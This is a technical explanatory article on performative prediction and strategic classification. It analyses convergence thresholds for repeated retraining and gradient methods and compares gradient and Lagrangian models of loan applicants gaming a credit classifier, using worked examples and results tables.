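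The price example suggests that the stricter condition on ε in the RGD theorem is an artifact of the proof. With a step size of 1, the RGD update is θₜ − (θₜ − average price), which sets the guide to the average price, just as RRM does. The theorem for RRM guarantees convergence for every ε below 1, while the theorem for RGD covers the same procedure only for ε below 0.2.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues settled the question later in 2020. They proved that RGD converges whenever ε < γ/β, provided that the step size is suitable and the stable model lies inside the allowed range. Let d be the difference θₜ − θ_PS and g the average gradient on the current data. One step then gives

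‖new d‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 2η(g·d) + η²‖g‖²

The middle term measures progress toward the stable model. If the data stayed as they are under the stable model, strong convexity would make g·d at least γ‖d‖². The shift in the data can take away at most εβ‖d‖², which leaves at least (γ − εβ)‖d‖². The last term represents the risk of overshooting, and smoothness keeps ‖g‖² below 2(1 + ε²)β²‖d‖². So each step multiplies the squared distance by at most

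1 − 2η(γ − εβ) + 2η²(1 + ε²)β²

If ε is below γ/β, the middle term is negative. Halving the step size halves the progress but quarters the overshoot, so a small enough step always brings the model closer. The earlier proof allowed larger steps, but for the pull of the loss it used a value of only βγ/(β + γ) per unit of distance, which is half of γ when β and γ are equal.

They also proved that no better general threshold is possible. For any ε above γ/β, they constructed a problem on which every gradient step, large or small, moves the model farther from the stable one. At exactly γ/β, the same construction has no stable model. The threshold is therefore γ/β for both RGD and RRM.

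The proof uses a conservative step size. For the price guide with ε = 0.5, the step size is 0.2, and the proof guarantees that each round removes at least 5 percent of the remaining distance. Each round actually removes 10 percent at that step size, and would remove 25 percent at a step size of 0.5.

### Why the wrong gradient still points the right way

RGD can converge to the stable model even though it never uses data from D(θ_PS), the distribution that model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why with an argument by Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Lin Xiao. If the population were fixed at D(θ_PS), ordinary gradient descent would lead to the stable model. RGD computes its gradients on D(θₜ) instead, so each gradient contains an error.

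Joint smoothness and sensitivity limit the length of this error to εβ‖θₜ − θ_PS‖. Strong convexity makes the correct gradient at least γ‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ long. The error is therefore at most ρ = εβ/γ times as long as the correct gradient. When ρ < 1, adding the error turns the gradient by less than 90 degrees. The turn is at most 30 degrees when ρ is 0.5 and about 64 degrees when ρ is 0.9.

Because the tilt stays below 90 degrees, a small step along the negative gradient still reduces the loss on the frozen data. The error also shrinks in proportion to the distance from the stable model, so it reaches zero there and does not make retraining settle at a nearby model instead.

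Drusvyatskiy (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, illustrated the argument with two parameters. Deploying the model (x₁, x₂) produces data centred on (ρx₂, ρx₁), and the stable model is (0, 0). Suppose the bank deploys (1, 1). The data then centre on (ρ, ρ), and a gradient step moves the model toward that point, which is closer to the stable model if ρ is below 1 and further away if ρ is above 1. If the bank deploys (1, −1) instead, the data centre on (−ρ, ρ), on the opposite side of the origin, so a small step always moves the model closer to the stable model. With ρ = 1.25, retraining by small steps therefore fails only because the reaction reinforces the model along the direction (1, 1).

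### What changes when the bank has only samples

With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee only that the model very probably settles within a chosen distance δ of the stable model. Their proof for RERM treats sampling error as extra sensitivity. It requires samples large enough to keep the earth mover's distance between the sample and the population below εδ. While the model is more than δ from the stable model, this error is no larger than the allowance for people's reactions, which is ε per unit of distance from the stable model. The two add up to at most 2ε per unit of distance, so RERM needs ε < γ/(2β), half the limit for RRM.

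For REGD, their theorem gives the same limit on ε as for RGD, without halving it. But it also states that the model will be within δ of the stable model after

log(‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖/δ) / (η[βγ/(β + γ) − ε(3ηβ² + 2β)])

rounds. The expression in square brackets is positive only if ε is below half the stated limit. Above that, the formula gives a negative number of rounds for a model that starts outside the neighbourhood, which is meaningless.

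The appendix confirms that half the limit is what the proof supports. It covers REGD in one sentence, which tells the reader to repeat the argument for RERM with the steps of the RGD proof. Doing so replaces ε with 2ε throughout, and the condition becomes

ε < γ / [2(β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)]

The mistake can probably be fixed. The factor of 2 comes from allowing the sampling error to be as large as the reaction. With larger samples, the bank could keep the error to a tenth of the reaction, and 2ε would become 1.1ε. The limit for REGD could come as close as desired to the limit for RGD, but this would require more data and a different formula for the number of rounds.

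For the price guide with a step size of 0.5, the conditions compare as follows:

| Procedure | What the 2020 proofs of Perdomo and colleagues cover |
|---|---|
| RRM | ε below 1 |
| RERM | ε below 0.5 |
| RGD | ε below about 0.29 |
| REGD | ε below about 0.14 |

The actual threshold is 1 for all four. Each gradient step multiplies the guide's distance from its stable value by 0.5 + 0.5ε, which is less than 1 whenever ε is less than 1. Sampling error doesn't change this threshold, but it makes the guide fluctuate around the stable value, and the fluctuations grow as the reaction gets stronger. With 100 prices per round, the guide's standard deviation rises from about 0.08 at ε = 0.5 to 0.16 at 0.9 and 0.5 at 0.99.

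The original guarantee for REGD is thus conservative, since it covers much less than what works. Even the guide with ε = 0.5, for which retraining settles without difficulty, is outside the range of the 2020 proofs for both gradient procedures. "Conservative" here describes only the proofs, not whether the resulting model treats people cautiously.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues closed most of the gap for samples as well, by showing that greedy deploy, which uses one record per round, converges for every ε below γ/β. Their theorem assumes a limit on how much the gradients vary and step sizes that shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The shrinking steps average out the sampling error, so the model converges instead of continuing to fluctuate around the stable point. The expected squared distance to that point falls at the same 1/t rate as in ordinary training, but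 with γ − εβ in place of the curvature γ. The population's reaction in effect reduces the curvature, and at ε = γ/β no guaranteed curvature remains.

### Past the threshold

A stable model can still exist when ε exceeds γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues proved that at least one exists if the allowed range of parameters is closed and bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and ε is finite. However, a stable model may not be sensible. If the publisher in the example with ε = 1.5 never let the guide exceed 100, a guide of 100 would be stable only because the average price of 160 is above the cap.

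Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether another algorithm could efficiently find stable models where retraining fails, and proved that finding even an approximately stable model is, in general, PPAD-complete when ρ is slightly above 1. The problem is then as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which computer scientists think an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The result holds even for a squared loss and a population that responds linearly, as in the price example. The difficulty comes from having many parameters with limits on each, since finding a single stable guide price takes only a line of algebra.

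How far the ratio ρ must exceed 1 for the problem to be hard depends on the accuracy required. For a rough approximation, the hard cases have a ρ that exceeds 1 by a fixed amount, while for a very precise one they begin just above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm for cases where ρ exceeds 1 by much less than the permitted error.

These results concern a bank that uses a single model. Farina and Perdomo proved that a bank that chooses at random among the models it has produced can reach a stable mixture, however large ε is.

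## How did the original experiment model strategic loan applicants, and what did it find?

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank. The customers' records were real, but a formula determined how customers reacted to the bank's model.

### Turning the game into a distribution map

To produce one record from D(θ), the simulation draws a person (x, y) from the base population (people as they were before any model), replaces x with that person's best response x′, and keeps y. The best response maximizes the benefit u(x′, θ) minus the cost c(x′, x), so the simulation needs a formula for each. For the benefit, Perdomo and colleagues chose −θ·x′, where θ·x′ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Their bank used logistic regression, in which the predicted probability of default rises with this sum along an S-shaped curve, so applicants want the sum to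 be low. The cost was

c(x′, x) = ‖x′ − x‖² / (2ε)

A change twice as large therefore costs four times as much, and a larger ε makes every change cheaper.

Suppose an applicant lowers a single feature, with weight θⱼ, by an amount d. The benefit is θⱼd and the cost is d²/(2ε). The first small reduction costs almost nothing, but each further one costs more, and the applicant stops when the extra cost, d/ε per unit, equals the extra benefit, θⱼ. This gives d = εθⱼ. If the weight is negative, d is negative too, and the applicant raises the feature. Benefits and costs both add up across features, so the same rule applies to each feature separately. Writing S for the features that applicants can change, the best response is

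x′_S = x_S − εθ_S

For example, with ε = 0.5 and a weight of 0.4, everyone lowers the feature by 0.2, which brings a benefit of 0.08 and a cost of 0.04.

The cost parameter shares its symbol with sensitivity because the two are equal here. If the bank deploys φ instead of θ, each person ends up a distance of ε‖θ_S − φ_S‖ from where they would have been. Moving every record by that distance turns one population into the other, so the earth mover's distance between them is no greater. It is also no smaller, because the average features of the two populations differ by the same amount, and an average can't move farther than the records do on average. Therefore

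W(D(θ), D(φ)) = ε‖θ_S − φ_S‖ ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

The two sides are equal when the models differ only in their weights on changeable features, so no number smaller than ε would work.

### What the formula assumes about applicants

The experiment assumes that every applicant knows the model's exact weights on the changeable features and that all applicants face the same costs. It also keeps the outcome y fixed, so someone who closes two credit lines to look safer is as likely to default as before.

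The formula also places no limits on the features, so an applicant can end up with a fractional or negative number of credit lines. The simulator's code, which the research team released in the software package WhyNot, only subtracts εθ from the changeable features.

A less obvious assumption is that applicants value a given fall in θ·x equally, wherever they start. Under the formula, applicants with predicted probabilities of 50 and 99 percent therefore make the same change, and so does an applicant whom the bank would have approved anyway. If applicants cared about the predicted probability itself, the one at 50 percent would make a change about 25 times as large as the one at 99 percent (for small changes), because the S-shaped curve is about 25 times as steep there.

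The population therefore shifts in one direction without changing shape. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, call a map of this kind a location family. The shift lowers θ·x by ε‖θ_S‖² for every applicant, so the deployed model still ranks them in the same order. A bank that knew the size of the shift could cancel its effect by adding a constant to every score. Real gaming can do more damage because it can change the ranking. For example, if only some parents buy books to impress an admissions model, their children move ahead of others who were equally qualified.

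The framework requires applicants to have no memory, so the simulator returns them all to their original records before each round. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) objects that the cost of a change also depends on a person's existing features, which earlier models may have influenced.

WhyNot has an option to turn on memory, which makes applicants start each round from their latest features. They then shift by another −εθ every round, even when the bank keeps the same model. After five rounds they have moved by −5εθ, and the shift keeps growing. A fixed model therefore has no single distribution D(θ), so the theory of the 2020 paper no longer applies.

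### The bank and its data

The base population came from "Give Me Some Credit", a dataset on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Perdomo and colleagues used a subset of 18,357 people, half of whom had defaulted. Each record had ten features, including age, monthly income and the number of open credit lines. Applicants could change three of these features, including the number of credit lines, but not their age.

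The research team rescaled each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes ε easier to interpret. If a changeable feature has a weight of 0.1, applicants shift it by a tenth of a standard deviation when ε is 1 and by ten standard deviations when ε is 100.

The bank's loss was logistic loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ was 1,000 divided by the number of people, or about 0.054. The penalty supplies all of the guaranteed curvature, so γ is also about 0.054. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, who used the same setup later in 2020, reported a β of 4.72 for the original records, so the threshold γ/β is about 0.011. At that value of ε, even a weight of 1 would lead applicants to change a feature by only about a ninetieth of a standard deviation.

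Perdomo and colleagues treated the 18,357 people as the entire population and used all of them in every round. They therefore tested RRM and RGD, not REGD.

### What happened when the bank retrained

Perdomo and colleagues ran both procedures with ε set to 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, and measured how much the model changed in each round. A model that stops changing under either procedure is stable.

With small ε, RRM converged in a few rounds, and RGD converged more slowly. Perdomo and colleagues plotted about 60 rounds of RRM and about 3,000 of RGD. With large ε, both procedures diverged.

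Perdomo and colleagues also tracked the performative risk during RRM at ε = 80, recording the loss after each refit and each deployment. Measured on applicants who had already changed their features, the loss stayed near 0.61 or 0.62 and accuracy near 70 percent. For comparison, a model that gave everyone a 50 percent chance of default would have a loss of 0.69 and would be right half the time on these balanced data. Accuracy and loss moved together closely enough that they considered the loss a good stand-in for accuracy.

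According to their appendix, only ε = 0.01 met the convergence condition for RRM, and no setting met the one for RGD. With the largest step size that the RGD theorem allows, ε would have to be below about 0.003 to meet that condition. The sharper theorem of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues covers RGD at ε = 0.01, but with a step size of about 0.00015. At that step size, the theorem guarantees only after several million rounds that the model has covered 99 percent of the distance to the stable one.

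Retraining nevertheless converged far outside these limits. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later ran RRM until it converged to find the stable model, so that they could measure how close other procedures came to it. Their experiments included ε = 100, about 9,000 times the threshold.

These runs are consistent with the theorems, but they show that the threshold is a poor predictor of when retraining will fail on this problem. However, they cover only one kind of reaction, a uniform shift of the whole population, which is unusually easy for a bank to correct.

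### Why a uniform slide is easy to correct, and when it isn't

Logistic regression usually includes an intercept, a constant that the model adds to every applicant's θ·x. The WhyNot settings list 11 parameters, one for each of the ten features plus the intercept. If the bank can adjust the intercept freely, it can completely cancel a uniform shift. The best weights for the shifted data are the same as before, and only the intercept changes. Under RRM, the bank would find those weights at the first refit and the matching intercept at the second. Further refits would change nothing, whatever the value of ε.

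The loss function in WhyNot excludes the intercept from the penalty, but the formula that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues published for the same setup penalizes every parameter. With an unpenalized intercept and exact refits, RRM could not have diverged as Perdomo and colleagues reported, so their intercept must have been penalized or missing, or their refits must have stopped before reaching the minimum. An unpenalized intercept would also break the theorems' assumption of strong convexity, since the penalty would no longer add curvature in that direction.

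Perdomo and colleagues' appendix also contains a smaller example with two features, in which the classifier oscillates instead of settling. A calculation with one feature and no intercept shows how this can happen. Let the feature x have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, code default as 1 and repayment as −1, and let half of the people default. Suppose the correlation between x and the outcome is 0.5 and the bank fits a weight θ by least squares, without a penalty. After everyone shifts by −εθₜ, the best weight is

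θₜ₊₁ = 0.5 / (1 + ε²θₜ²)

The slide appears in the denominator because it moves everyone's feature away from zero. Without an intercept, a large weight would then give nearly everyone the same prediction, although only half of them default. The bank does better with a small weight. But applicants hardly react to a small weight, so the next round's data look almost like the original records and the bank raises the weight again.

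| Refits so far | Weight if ε = 2 | Weight if ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Later | settles at 0.34 | alternates between 0.48 and 0.02 |

In this example, refitting settles when ε is below 4. At ε = 4, the stable weight is 0.25 and moves people by one standard deviation. At ε = 10, a stable weight still exists at about 0.15, but with full refits the weight jumps back and forth across it. Small gradient steps would reach the stable weight, while step sizes above about 0.25 would overshoot it. The divergence of RGD in the credit experiment may likewise have depended on the step size as well as on how strongly applicants reacted.

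### One applicant at a time

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reused the simulator to study a bank that sees only one applicant at a time. In each step, they drew a random person from the 18,357, applied the shift −εθ for the most recently deployed model, and gave the bank only that record. This added the sampling error that the first experiment left out. They compared greedy deploy, which releases a new model after every applicant, with lazy deploy, which waits for several. Since greedy deploy is a form of REGD, this was a much closer test of REGD than the original experiment. They repeated each run 30 times because the results depended on which applicants were drawn.

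At ε = 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.011, greedy deploy did better. Applicants barely react at this setting (a weight of 1 moves them by a thousandth of a standard deviation), so learning from them is almost the same as ordinary training.

At ε = 100, lazy deploy did much better than greedy deploy, and it improved further when the bank let the number of applicants between releases grow more quickly. The theoretical step size for greedy deploy was unusable at this setting because its formula divides by γ − εβ, which is about −472 here, so the steps would have had the wrong sign. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues dropped ε from the formula, gave both methods the same initial step size, and multiplied it by 100 because this saved time in trial runs. Greedy deploy's poor result at ε = 100 therefore applies to one improvised step-size schedule, and a different one might have worked better.

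## What does the method miss when people face a yes-or-no decision?

Applicants in the credit simulation wanted the lowest predicted risk they could get at a reasonable cost. That goal makes sense if the bank uses the prediction to set interest rates, because every reduction then saves the applicant money. But a bank that only approves or refuses loans treats applicants who barely qualify the same as those who qualify easily, so a lower predicted risk helps an applicant only if it changes the decision.

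If a bank runs REGD on simulated applicants who pursue a better score, but real applicants only want approval, the bank will train its model on behaviour that does not occur.

### The exact best response

In Hardt and colleagues' game, a person with features x chooses the features z that maximize f(z) − c(x, z), where f(z) is the label (1 or −1) and c(x, z) is the cost of the change. A rejected applicant therefore makes the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance, as long as it costs less than 2. The 2 only sets the unit of cost, since halving both the value of acceptance and every cost would leave everyone's behavior the same.

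Suppose the bank looks at a single feature, x, gives each applicant the score θx, with θ positive, and accepts everyone whose score is above 0. (A high score is good here, whereas in the credit simulation it meant a high risk of default.) Let the cost of moving from x to z be ½(z − x)². A rejected applicant has to move to 0, or strictly to a point just past it, which costs ½x². This is less than 2, the gain from being accepted, when x is above −2. So everyone between −2 and 0 moves to 0, and everyone else stays where they are.

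Linear scores with several features, h(x) = w·x + b, work the same way. The cheapest way to cross the decision boundary is to go straight toward it, and the distance is d = |h(x)|/‖w‖. If the cost of a change is ‖z − x‖²/(2ε), crossing costs d²/(2ε), so a rejected applicant crosses when d is less than 2√ε and ends up at

x − h(x)w/‖w‖²

Both papers by Geary and colleagues on non-linear classifiers give a version of this formula that divides by ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖² and compares the score, not the distance, with 2. Their version is correct only when the weights have length 1 and ε is 1. In the example with one feature and θ = 4, it would move an applicant from −0.3 to 0.9 instead of 0. It would also leave an applicant at −1 in place, although the cost of crossing would be only 0.5.

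### What changes when the score replaces the decision

The gradient response replaces the decision f with the score h, so that a computer can follow the slope. Each applicant then maximizes h(z) − c(x, z). In the example with one feature, this is θz − ½(z − x)², which is highest at

z = x + θ

Everyone moves by θ, wherever they start. This is the uniform shift −εθ of the credit simulation with ε = 1 and the sign reversed. With θ = 1, it compares with the exact best response as follows:

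| Starting point | Exact best response | Gradient response | Cost of exact response | Cost of gradient response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The applicant at −0.5 overshoots the boundary and incurs four times the necessary cost. The one at −1.5 falls short, even though acceptance would have cost 1.125 and left a net gain of 0.875. Those at −3 and 1 incur a cost without changing the decision.

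Geary and colleagues add two checks after computing a response. If the applicant's new features would still lead to rejection, or if reaching them costs 2 or more, the simulation restores the original features. In the table, the checks return the applicants at −3 and −1.5 to where they started. The applicant at −3 should stay there, but the one at −1.5 has a profitable move that the checks cannot find. The checks also allow the needless moves by the applicants at −0.5 and 1, because both moves lead to acceptance at a cost below 2.

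### One classifier, many predictions

The classifier accepts everyone above 0 whatever the value of θ, so changing θ from 1 to 0.1 or 4 doesn't change who is accepted and shouldn't change how anyone behaves. But under the gradient response, changing θ changes how far everyone moves.

| θ | Cost of the predicted move | Who crosses before the checks | Who crosses after the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
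| 0.1 | 0.005 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 |
| 1.9 | 1.805 | −1.9 to 0 | −1.9 to 0 |
| 4 | 8 | −4 to 0 | nobody |
| Exact response, any θ | up to 2 | −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 |

At θ = 0.1, the predicted moves are so small that only applicants right next to the boundary cross it. At θ = 4, everyone's predicted move costs 8, so the checks cancel all of them and the simulation predicts that nobody will game the classifier by changing features to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

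Ordinary training choices affect this scale. A penalty on large weights makes θ smaller, and long training with logistic loss on easily separated data makes it larger. Neural networks have the same problem, since multiplying every parameter in the last layer by 4 multiplies the score by 4 without changing any decision.

With a linear score, the predicted move does not depend on the cut-off either. Suppose the bank starts to require x above 2, so the score becomes θ(x − 2). Real applicants between 0 and 2 would move up to 2, while those between −2 and 0 would give up because the cut-off would be too far away. If the people who started above 0 are the ones who will repay, the bank would accept exactly the right applicants, although some would have to change their features to qualify. The gradient response still moves everyone by θ. The checks make the outcome depend partly on the cut-off, because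 they determine who keeps the new features, but with θ = 1 only the applicants between 1 and 2 would cross the cut-off.

The exact response also changes the assumptions that the convergence theorems need. Suppose that 5 percent of applicants start within each unit of x, and that the bank adjusts only its cut-off. If it raises the cut-off by 0.01, about 10 percent of applicants move up by another 0.01. Another 0.05 percent, who can no longer reach the cut-off, keep their original features instead of moving by almost 2. Each group adds about 0.001 to the earth mover's distance, so the population shifts by about 0.2 per unit change in the cut-off.

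This sensitivity is finite because only a few applicants are right at the limit of how far they will change their features to pass. A simulation that reuses a fixed list of people has no finite sensitivity, because an arbitrarily small change in the cut-off can make one person's features jump by 2. On a list of 100 people, that moves the distribution by 0.02. The uniform shift in the original experiment avoided such jumps because a small change in the weights always caused a small change in everyone's features.

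### Searching for the cheapest acceptance

Geary and colleagues proposed the Lagrangian response in 2025 to keep the yes-or-no decision while still letting a computer follow slopes. They restate the applicant's problem as finding the z with the lowest cost c(x, z), subject to two constraints:

- h(z) ≥ 0, so that the bank accepts the applicant
- c(x, z) < 2, so that acceptance is worth the cost

In practice they require the score to be at least some small positive margin m, to make sure that the applicant lands on the accepted side. They then combine the cost and the constraints in a single function, called a Lagrangian:

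L = c(x, z) − λ[h(z) − m] + μ[c(x, z) − 2]

The multipliers λ and μ are adjustable penalties that can't go below 0. The λ term adds to L while the score is too low, and the μ term adds to L while the cost is too high. The computer changes z to reduce L and changes the multipliers to increase it. While the applicant remains on the rejected side, λ keeps growing and pulls z harder toward acceptance. Once z is past the decision boundary by some margin, λ shrinks. The 2026 paper by Geary and colleagues has a plus sign in front of λ, which would reward applicants for staying rejected. The 2025 version has the correct sign.

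Consider the applicant at −1.5 when θ = 1, ignoring the tiny margin. Crossing is affordable, so μ stays at 0, and for a given λ the function L is lowest at

z = x + λθ

The search begins at z = −1.5 with λ = 0. The computer updates z and then λ, using a step size of 0.5 for each. z moves to −1.13, −0.66 and −0.26, overshoots to about 0.17, and settles at 0, where λ is 1.5. If θ were 4, λ would settle at 0.375, but z would still end at 0. The multiplier compensates for the scale of the score, so the prediction depends only on where the boundary lies.

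The gradient response is the same formula with λ fixed at 1 and μ at 0, which explains both of its errors. When θ = 1, the applicant at −0.5 needs a λ of 0.5 to stop at the boundary, and the applicant at −1.5 needs a λ of 1.5. Fixing λ at 1 therefore moves the first applicant past the boundary and leaves the second short of it.

For the applicant at −3, no point satisfies both constraints, because reaching 0 would cost 4.5. The multipliers therefore keep growing, and z is left at whatever value it has when the computation stops. The checks restore the original features, so this applicant correctly stays at −3.

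### When the search finds the right answer

The search follows slopes, so it can stop at a change that has a lower cost than any similar change but not the lowest cost overall. Geary and colleagues therefore guarantee an exact best response only when every such local optimum is also a global one. Their example is a score and a cost that are both convex, or bowl-shaped, in the applicant's features.

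The score should be required to be concave, not convex. Suppose the score is z² − 1, which is convex, and an applicant starts at 0.5. The bank accepts anyone at 1 or above and anyone at −1 or below. Moving to 1 has a cost of 0.125 and moving to −1 has a cost of 1.125, and each is the lowest-cost way to be accepted on its own side. A search that reaches the negative side could therefore stop at −1. A concave, or dome-shaped, score prevents this because the accepted region is then a single piece with no dents. Linear scores are both convex and concave, so the guarantee holds for them.

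Most neural networks have scores that are neither. The 2025 paper also tests input-convex neural networks, whose scores are convex in the features by design. When high scores lead to acceptance, convexity does not meet the guarantee's condition.

Geary and colleagues compared the responses on a linear classifier trained to separate two generated clouds of points, one for each label. Under the gradient response, some points went too far past the boundary, and others that could have crossed for slightly less than 2 did not cross. The Lagrangian response matched the exact response. Since theory guarantees this match for a linear score, the test mainly confirms that the search works on easy data.

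### Measuring closeness to an unknown answer

For a neural network, nobody can usually compute the exact best response, so there is nothing to compare an approximation with directly. In 2026 Geary and colleagues proposed a way to rank approximations anyway. Their measure, agreement, depends only on which people a response predicts will game the classifier. For two responses, it is

agreement = people whom both predict will game / people whom at least one predicts will game

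An agreement of 1 means that the two responses pick out the same people, and 0 means that they have nobody in common.

Suppose 400 rejected applicants are spread evenly between −4 and 0 in the one-feature example. Under the exact response, the 200 applicants above −2 game the classifier. With θ = 1, the gradient response predicts that 100 of those 200 will do so and nobody else, so its agreement with the exact response is 100/200, or 0.5. With θ = 4 and no checks, it predicts that all 400 will, and agreement is still 0.5 (200/400), because half of them would lose more by gaming the classifier than they would gain from acceptance.

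To make the number of people informative, Geary and colleagues require a response to be "reputable", meaning that everyone it predicts will game the classifier would also do so under the exact best response. Any response that passes the two checks is reputable. If someone moves from rejection to acceptance at a cost below 2, crossing is profitable, so they would also cross when responding optimally, perhaps at a lower cost.

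A reputable response can miss people but can't add false ones. The people whom both it and the exact response pick out are then simply the people it picks out, and the people whom at least one picks out are everyone who could profitably game the classifier. The formula becomes

agreement with the exact response = people it predicts will game / people who could profitably game

The denominator is usually unknown, but it is the same for every response to the same classifier, so the response that predicts more gaming has the higher agreement. The published proof starts by assuming that one response picks out everyone the other does. That assumption may not hold, but this counting argument does not need it.

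Agreement doesn't measure how far people move. In the example, the gradient response with θ = 1.9 has an agreement of 0.95, but it moves an applicant from −0.1 to 1.8 at a cost of 1.805, when a cost of 0.005 would have been enough. REGD trains on the altered features, so its training data can be misleading even when agreement is high.

### How much gaming each response found

Geary and colleagues tested both responses on nine datasets, including Give Me Some Credit, which the original credit experiment used, and seven from a collection called TALENT. On each dataset, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on the original records, without allowing for gaming. They then computed both responses, applied the checks and recorded the share of people, or "points", that gamed the classifier under each.

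| Dataset | Linear, gradient | Linear, Lagrangian | Network, gradient | Network, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Customer Churn | 3.05% | 24.45% | 0.40% | 12.80% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 1.27% | 6.02% | 1.67% | 4.70% |
| Employee | 0.00% | 0.32% | 17.29% | 15.57% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 3.83% | 24.92% | 4.97% | 20.85% |
| Houses | 1.45% | 10.76% | 1.31% | 9.54% |
| HR Analytics | 3.76% | 8.77% | 4.38% | 13.26% |
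| Mobile c36 | 34.98% | 37.64% | 0.00% | 28.75% |
| Statlog | 1.50% | 32.00% | 1.50% | 25.50% |
| Water Quality | 0.00% | 16.76% | 0.73% | 12.75% |

The Lagrangian response found more gaming in 17 of the 18 comparisons. For the linear model on Give Me Some Credit, it found 24.92 percent, compared with 3.83 percent, so its agreement with the exact response was about 6.5 times as high. The 95 percent margins in that comparison were below one percentage point, far too small to explain the difference.

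The exception is the neural network on the Employee data, where the gradient response found 17.29 percent and the Lagrangian response 15.57 percent. The margins of about 1.2 points overlap, so the order might be different on another sample. But every point that either response found can profitably game the classifier, so the Lagrangian search must have missed at least 1.72 percent of the points that the gradient response found, measured as a share of all points. It may have reached a local optimum or stopped too early.

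The gradient response gives its most erratic results on Mobile c36. With the linear model, it found nearly as much gaming as the Lagrangian response, but with the network it found none. The one-feature example suggests a possible reason. If the network's score was much steeper than the linear model's, the predicted moves may all have cost more than 2, and the checks would then have cancelled them.

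We can rank the two responses from these results, but we can't tell how close either is to the truth. Geary and colleagues write that they set the cost of changing features on each dataset so that about half of the points could game a linear classifier trained on the original data. If this applies to the linear models in the table, the Lagrangian response found only about half of the possible gaming on Give Me Some Credit and less than 1 percent on Employee.

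That would be surprising, since the Lagrangian response should be exact for linear scores. The classifiers used to set the costs may have differed from those in the table, or the search may have performed poorly. Geary and colleagues ran the search for a fixed 1,000 iterations and chose its settings separately for each dataset. The exact response has a simple formula for linear models and could settle the question, but the published comparison leaves it out.

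### The earlier credit results

In the 2025 paper, Geary and colleagues had already compared the two responses on Give Me Some Credit, but with classifiers trained to account for gaming to different degrees. They used REGD to train each type of classifier three times: with no response, with the gradient response and with the Lagrangian response. They then tested each classifier against the gradient and Lagrangian responses and recorded the share of points that gamed it.

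| Classifier | Response used in training | Gamed under gradient response | Gamed under Lagrangian response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 42.59% | 48.72% |
| Linear | Gradient | 60.74% | 66.00% |
| Linear | Lagrangian | 75.32% | 88.84% |
| Input-convex network | None | 26.60% | 79.80% |
| Input-convex network | Gradient | 22.47% | 57.91% |
| Input-convex network | Lagrangian | 16.99% | 58.43% |
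| Ordinary network | None | 60.76% | 61.16% |
| Ordinary network | Gradient | 61.90% | 62.16% |
| Ordinary network | Lagrangian | 44.18% | 69.58% |

The Lagrangian response found more gaming in every row. Geary and colleagues describe this as greater recall, meaning that it finds a larger share of the people who could profitably cross. But when the ordinary network was trained with no gaming or with only the gradient response, the two shares differed by less than half a percentage point, about one standard error. The other seven differences are much larger.

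For a linear model trained without accounting for gaming, the gradient response found most of the gaming that the Lagrangian response found in the 2025 paper, but less than a sixth of it in the 2026 paper. These figures are not directly comparable because the papers used different training losses for linear models and may have used different costs. Either difference could change the gradient response's share, which depends on the size of the weights and the cost of changing features.

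The linear classifier trained on Lagrangian responses has the highest share of gaming in the table, but it isn't necessarily the worst. A bank that expects applicants to improve their features can set a higher threshold for approval, and people who deserve a loan must then also change their features to get one. They count as gaming the classifier even though the bank is right to accept them.

Geary and colleagues show this on artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents. A network trained without gaming separated the original points well, but all the points that deserved rejection were close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. After REGD training with the Lagrangian response, the network did poorly on the original points. Once people had responded, it correctly classified everyone who deserved acceptance, and only some of the others crossed the boundary.

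The choice of response in training also affected accuracy on the credit data. The ordinary network trained on gradient responses was 50.08 percent accurate when people followed the Lagrangian response, about the same as random guessing. Training on Lagrangian responses raised this to 54.33 percent, but accuracy on unaltered records was then 62.49 percent, compared with 73.59 percent for the network trained without gaming.

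### What "less conservative and more cost-efficient" means

Geary and colleagues call their 2025 method "conservative" and "cost-efficient" without defining either term, but the two errors in their experiment with a linear classifier suggest what they mean.

In this reading, a response is conservative if it predicts too little gaming. The gradient response with θ = 1 is conservative because it leaves out everyone between −2 and −1, who could all profitably cross. "Conservative" describes the prediction about applicants, not the bank's lending or the conditions in REGD's convergence proofs. The gradient response isn't always conservative in this sense. With θ = 4 and no checks, it predicts twice as much gaming as would really occur in the group of 400.

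"Cost-efficient" then refers to the cost to applicants. The Lagrangian response searches for the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance, so the applicant at −0.5 incurs a cost of 0.125 instead of 0.5. The 2025 paper reports no running times, so it does not show that the method needs less computing. In the 2026 experiments, both responses ran for 1,000 iterations on each batch of training data.

### Who the simulated applicants are

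The evidence for the Lagrangian response on non-linear classifiers comes from a narrow range of models. Geary and colleagues acknowledge that in 2026 they tested only one kind of neural network, a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 128 units each. A multilayer perceptron passes the features through a few layers of simple calculations. The input-convex networks from 2025 are a restricted version of the same design.

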